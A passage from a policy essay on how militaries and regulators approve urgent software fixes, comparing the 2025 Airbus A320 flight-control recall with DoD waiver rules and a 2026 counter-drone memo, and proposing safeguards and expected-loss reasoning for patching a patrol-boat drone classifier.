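Aviation regulators moved much faster in November 2025, though they had an easier problem. On 30 October, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark had descended without a command from its pilots, and the autopilot corrected it after several seconds. Airbus did not name the flight, but Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* identifies it as the likely trigger for the response. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need. It suspected version L104 of the elevator aileron computer, which controls surfaces on the tail and wings.

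Airbus alerted airlines on 28 November, and European and American regulators issued emergency orders the same day. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2025) required airlines to replace L104 with the earlier L103+, or modify the computer to that standard, before an affected aircraft's first flight after 23:59 UTC on 29 November. An aircraft away from a workshop could make up to three flights without passengers to reach one.

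ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* gives the worldwide total. In the United States, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft, of which about 550 might need the work, at an estimated three hours each. On newer aircraft the remedy essentially reversed a recent software update, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*, while older ones apparently needed new hardware. The order never grounded the whole A320 family. Aircraft without the suspect version could keep flying, as could those that had already had the work.

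Regulators could act within a day largely because they were sending airlines back to a version that had already flown, whereas the Patriot correction was new code. Grounding the affected aircraft also cost money and disrupted a weekend's travel but did not put passengers in danger. Switching off an air-defence battery, by contrast, leaves the people it defends unprotected.

The haste caused some confusion. Airbus revised its instructions twice by 29 November, and the second revision clarified which aircraft were affected, according to EASA's *Notification of a Proposal to issue an Airworthiness Directive* (2026). The ch-aviation report on the recall named L104 as the version to install, but that was the version to remove. A mechanic would work from the order rather than a news report, but a tired crew on a pier could easily confuse the versions in the same way. An emergency message to the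 patrol boats should therefore quote the file's hash, as the approval does.

### The waiver for urgent military need

Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Only the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the three under secretaries who take part in those reviews may request a waiver. A flotilla commander who was losing boats would have to persuade one of them to request one.

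The waiver can remove the senior review and the conditions attached to it, but not the duties to test later changes and to have lawyers examine modifications, which are in other parts of the directive. The navy could use the waiver for change B, which lets a boat defend itself without a radio link. The waiver would not help with change C, the retrained classifier, because C needs no senior review. C is more likely to be urgent, since it is meant to recognise a drone that the boats now miss.

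The Deputy Secretary can also waive the condition on rapid reprogramming. A weapon rushed into service is more likely than most to need a quick correction, so a sensible waiver would leave that condition in place. The directive does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require a full review afterwards. The Deputy Secretary would have to write those terms into each waiver.

### The counter-drone memorandum

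Hegseth's memo of 28 September 2026 deals with slower, more ordinary delays. It concerns counter-drone weapons, so it could plausibly cover the patrol boats' guns. According to ExecutiveGov, approvers are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk, so that operators can use the weapon while others finish the paperwork. Because this requires some testing first, a wholly untested fix would not qualify.

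The memo also limits repeat safety reviews of the same configuration and sets a ten-day target for legal reviews, both of which should save time. Every approval step must have an owner, a deadline and a route for escalation. If an approver has not acted within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. Silence does not count as approval, which is the right choice. The 30-day deadline is for catching forgotten requests and is far too slow for an emergency, because the fleet would make about 860 patrols in that time.

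Hegseth's corrected copy, dated 5 November, leaves this approach in place. The changes Vincent describes concern lawyers. Hegseth removed references to a deputy general counsel for the new drone portfolio and a line about that lawyer helping to coordinate a fielding review. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the department's counter-drone work. The corrected copy also requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force.

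*Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the task force's spokesman, Adam Scher, as saying the memo works by "treating administrative delay as risk". There is a good case for this approach. Officials seldom have to explain delaying a good update, as they would approving a bad one, because nobody can prove that the boats lost in the meantime would have survived. Dhahran is a rare case in which investigators could establish both when the delay occurred and how many people died.

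The memo may favour approval too much. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation, which goes to a task force that exists to get these weapons into use. The published accounts mention no such explanation for an approval. An official with doubts and little time would find it easier to grant an interim approval than to defend a refusal. A fairer rule would require the same short record for both decisions, with an estimate of the harm that waiting or a mistake would cause.

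In February 2026, border officers at Fort Bliss, Texas, mistook party balloons for drug-cartel drones and shot them down with a laser lent by the Pentagon, according to The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Defending the Homeland*. Nobody had coordinated the shooting with the FAA, which then temporarily closed the airspace within 11 miles of El Paso's airport.

In November five departments, including Defense and Transportation, signed an agreement that brings the FAA in earlier. *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that the FAA will quickly assess the risks of proposed counter-drone systems and can restrict airspace if it wants more protection. The agencies have not published the text, so it is unclear whether the FAA could stop a system altogether. Hegseth said in the announcement that the department had shown on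 the southern border that lasers can be deployed "rapidly and safely alongside civilian aviation", but this is too favorable a description of a year that included the balloon incident.

### When an untested fix is the better bet

A rough calculation can help an approver decide whether to wait. Suppose a fleet loses one boat a week to a fault in the classifier. Engineers have a fix, but full testing would take two weeks. If crews load the fix untested, there is a 5% chance that it is bad and the fleet loses ten boats before crews can restore the old version. For simplicity, assume that a good fix ends the losses and that full testing catches every bad one.

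| Choice | Expected loss while waiting | Expected loss from a bad fix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test fully for two weeks | 2 boats | 0 | 2 boats |
| Load the fix now | 0 | 5% × 10 = 0.5 boats | 0.5 boats |
| Test for one day, which cuts the risk to 2% | 0.14 boats | 2% × 10 = 0.2 boats | 0.34 boats |
| Test fully, but avoid the worst waters, which cuts losses by three-quarters | 0.5 boats | 0 | 0.5 boats |

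Waiting for full tests without doing anything else is the worst choice by a wide margin. One day of testing is best here, because the first tests usually find the crudest faults. Each extra day loses a seventh of a boat, and each percentage point of risk removed saves a tenth of one, so another day of testing is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than about 1.4 percentage points.

The programme office could base the 5% estimate on how many earlier fixes failed their full tests. If 3 out of 60 did, the true rate is probably between 1% and 14%. Loading the fix now is better than waiting two weeks as long as the rate is below 20%, so the navy can be fairly confident in that choice even though the estimate is imprecise. It would be less confident if this fix were larger or more unusual than the previous 60.

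Comparing expected losses can also understate the risk of a disaster. If a fix had a 5% chance of sinking all forty boats, the expected loss would be two boats, the same as from waiting. But a navy can replace two boats, while losing all forty would leave the coast undefended. It should prefer the smaller, more certain loss, or load the fix on only part of the fleet.

The calculation changes more fundamentally if a bad fix could make the boats fire on the wrong vessel. Suppose the 5% is the chance that a boat sinks a fishing vessel and kills its crew of four. Loading the fix now would then save two uncrewed boats but cause an expected 0.2 deaths. The fishermen gain nothing from the fix, and nobody has asked whether they accept a risk that lets the navy keep its equipment. An approver could weigh the boats against the deaths by putting a price on a life, as road-safety officials do, but that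 would not account for either fact. The number of deaths also has no clear upper limit, because the boat could sink a ferry instead.

For a fix like that, the navy should either accept losing boats while it tests the fix, or install it along with a restriction that deals with the danger directly. It could require an operator to start every engagement. If operators then prevented nine in ten mistaken shots, expected deaths would fall from 0.2 to 0.02. It could also lock the guns, or keep the boats in harbour if they weren't needed on the coast for two weeks.

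This does not justify delaying every fix that affects a weapon. If the patrol boats were guarding a crewed ship, the unfixed fault could kill sailors, and the approver would have to weigh those deaths against any the new version might cause. The same was true at Dhahran, where an approver who counted only the deaths that a new version might cause would have left the old Patriot software in place.

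### How exceptions become routine

The main objection to emergency approval is that people get used to it. If the emergency route takes a day and the ordinary one takes two weeks, everybody who wants an update has a reason to call it urgent. Luck makes this worse. If each untested fix has a 5% chance of failing, there is about a 60% chance that ten in a row will all work (0.95^10). After ten successes, busy staff may well start to doubt that the tests are needed, although the eleventh fix is as risky as the first.

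Temporary approvals can also become permanent without anyone deciding that they should. If an interim approval lasts 90 days and the full review takes 120, somebody has to renew every approval before the review is finished. Renewal becomes routine, and reviewers give priority to weapons that are not yet in use.

Neither problem justifies abolishing the emergency route, since crews losing boats would probably find an unofficial one. Electronic warfare units limit the temptation by tying each level of urgency to what could happen if nothing changes. The navy could do the same and publish internally what share of updates take the emergency route. If a third did, the most likely reason would be that the ordinary route is too slow, and the navy should fix that instead of granting more exceptions.

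### What an emergency approval should contain

The Airbus order had most of the safeguards that the patrol boats would need:

| Safeguard | The Airbus order | An emergency fix to the boats' classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Named approver | The regulators that already oversee the aircraft | The programme manager, or a named deputy who can be reached at night |
| Narrow scope | Only aircraft with L104 in listed configurations had to change | One fix, only for boats that face the new drone |
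| Expiry date | None | Six weeks |
| Ready rollback | The remedy was itself a return to an earlier version | A signed package that restores the old classifier |
| Restricted use meanwhile | No passengers until the work was done | An operator starts every engagement |
| Later full review | Public comments after the order took effect | The full two-week tests, starting the same day |

The approver should normally be the person who would decide if the change were not urgent, because an emergency is a bad time to introduce someone new to the system. The independent tester should still be able to block the fix, but may have only a few hours to do so.

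An urgent update should exclude every change that can wait. Engineers who have been asking for a better chart display will be tempted to include it, but each addition adds another way for the fix to fail. EASA also barred airlines from converting unaffected aircraft to an affected configuration, which kept the problem from spreading while it was being fixed.

Approval for an emergency fix should expire because the fix adds something unproven. An expiry date suited the Airbus order less well, because that order removed a suspect version that nobody wanted back by default. When approval for a fix runs out, crews should restore the old classifier in harbour, since an automatic cut-off could disarm a boat on patrol. Anyone who wants an extension should have to ask a more senior official and show the test results so far.

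Later review is easy to neglect once the crisis has passed and the fix seems to work, but both regulators provided for it. US law let the FAA issue its rule without first taking public comments, on the ground that waiting would be impracticable and contrary to the public interest. The FAA invited comments until 19 February 2026 instead, and could still amend the rule. In April, after aircraft had flown under its emergency order for five months, EASA proposed a replacement that defined the affected computers more precisely, allowed airlines to install suitable versions other than L103+, and clarified what they had to change in the flight manuals.

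The navy should book the test range and testers for the boats before it signs the emergency approval. If the fix fails a safety test in the second week, the approval should end that day, even if it has a month left and no boat has yet done anything wrong.
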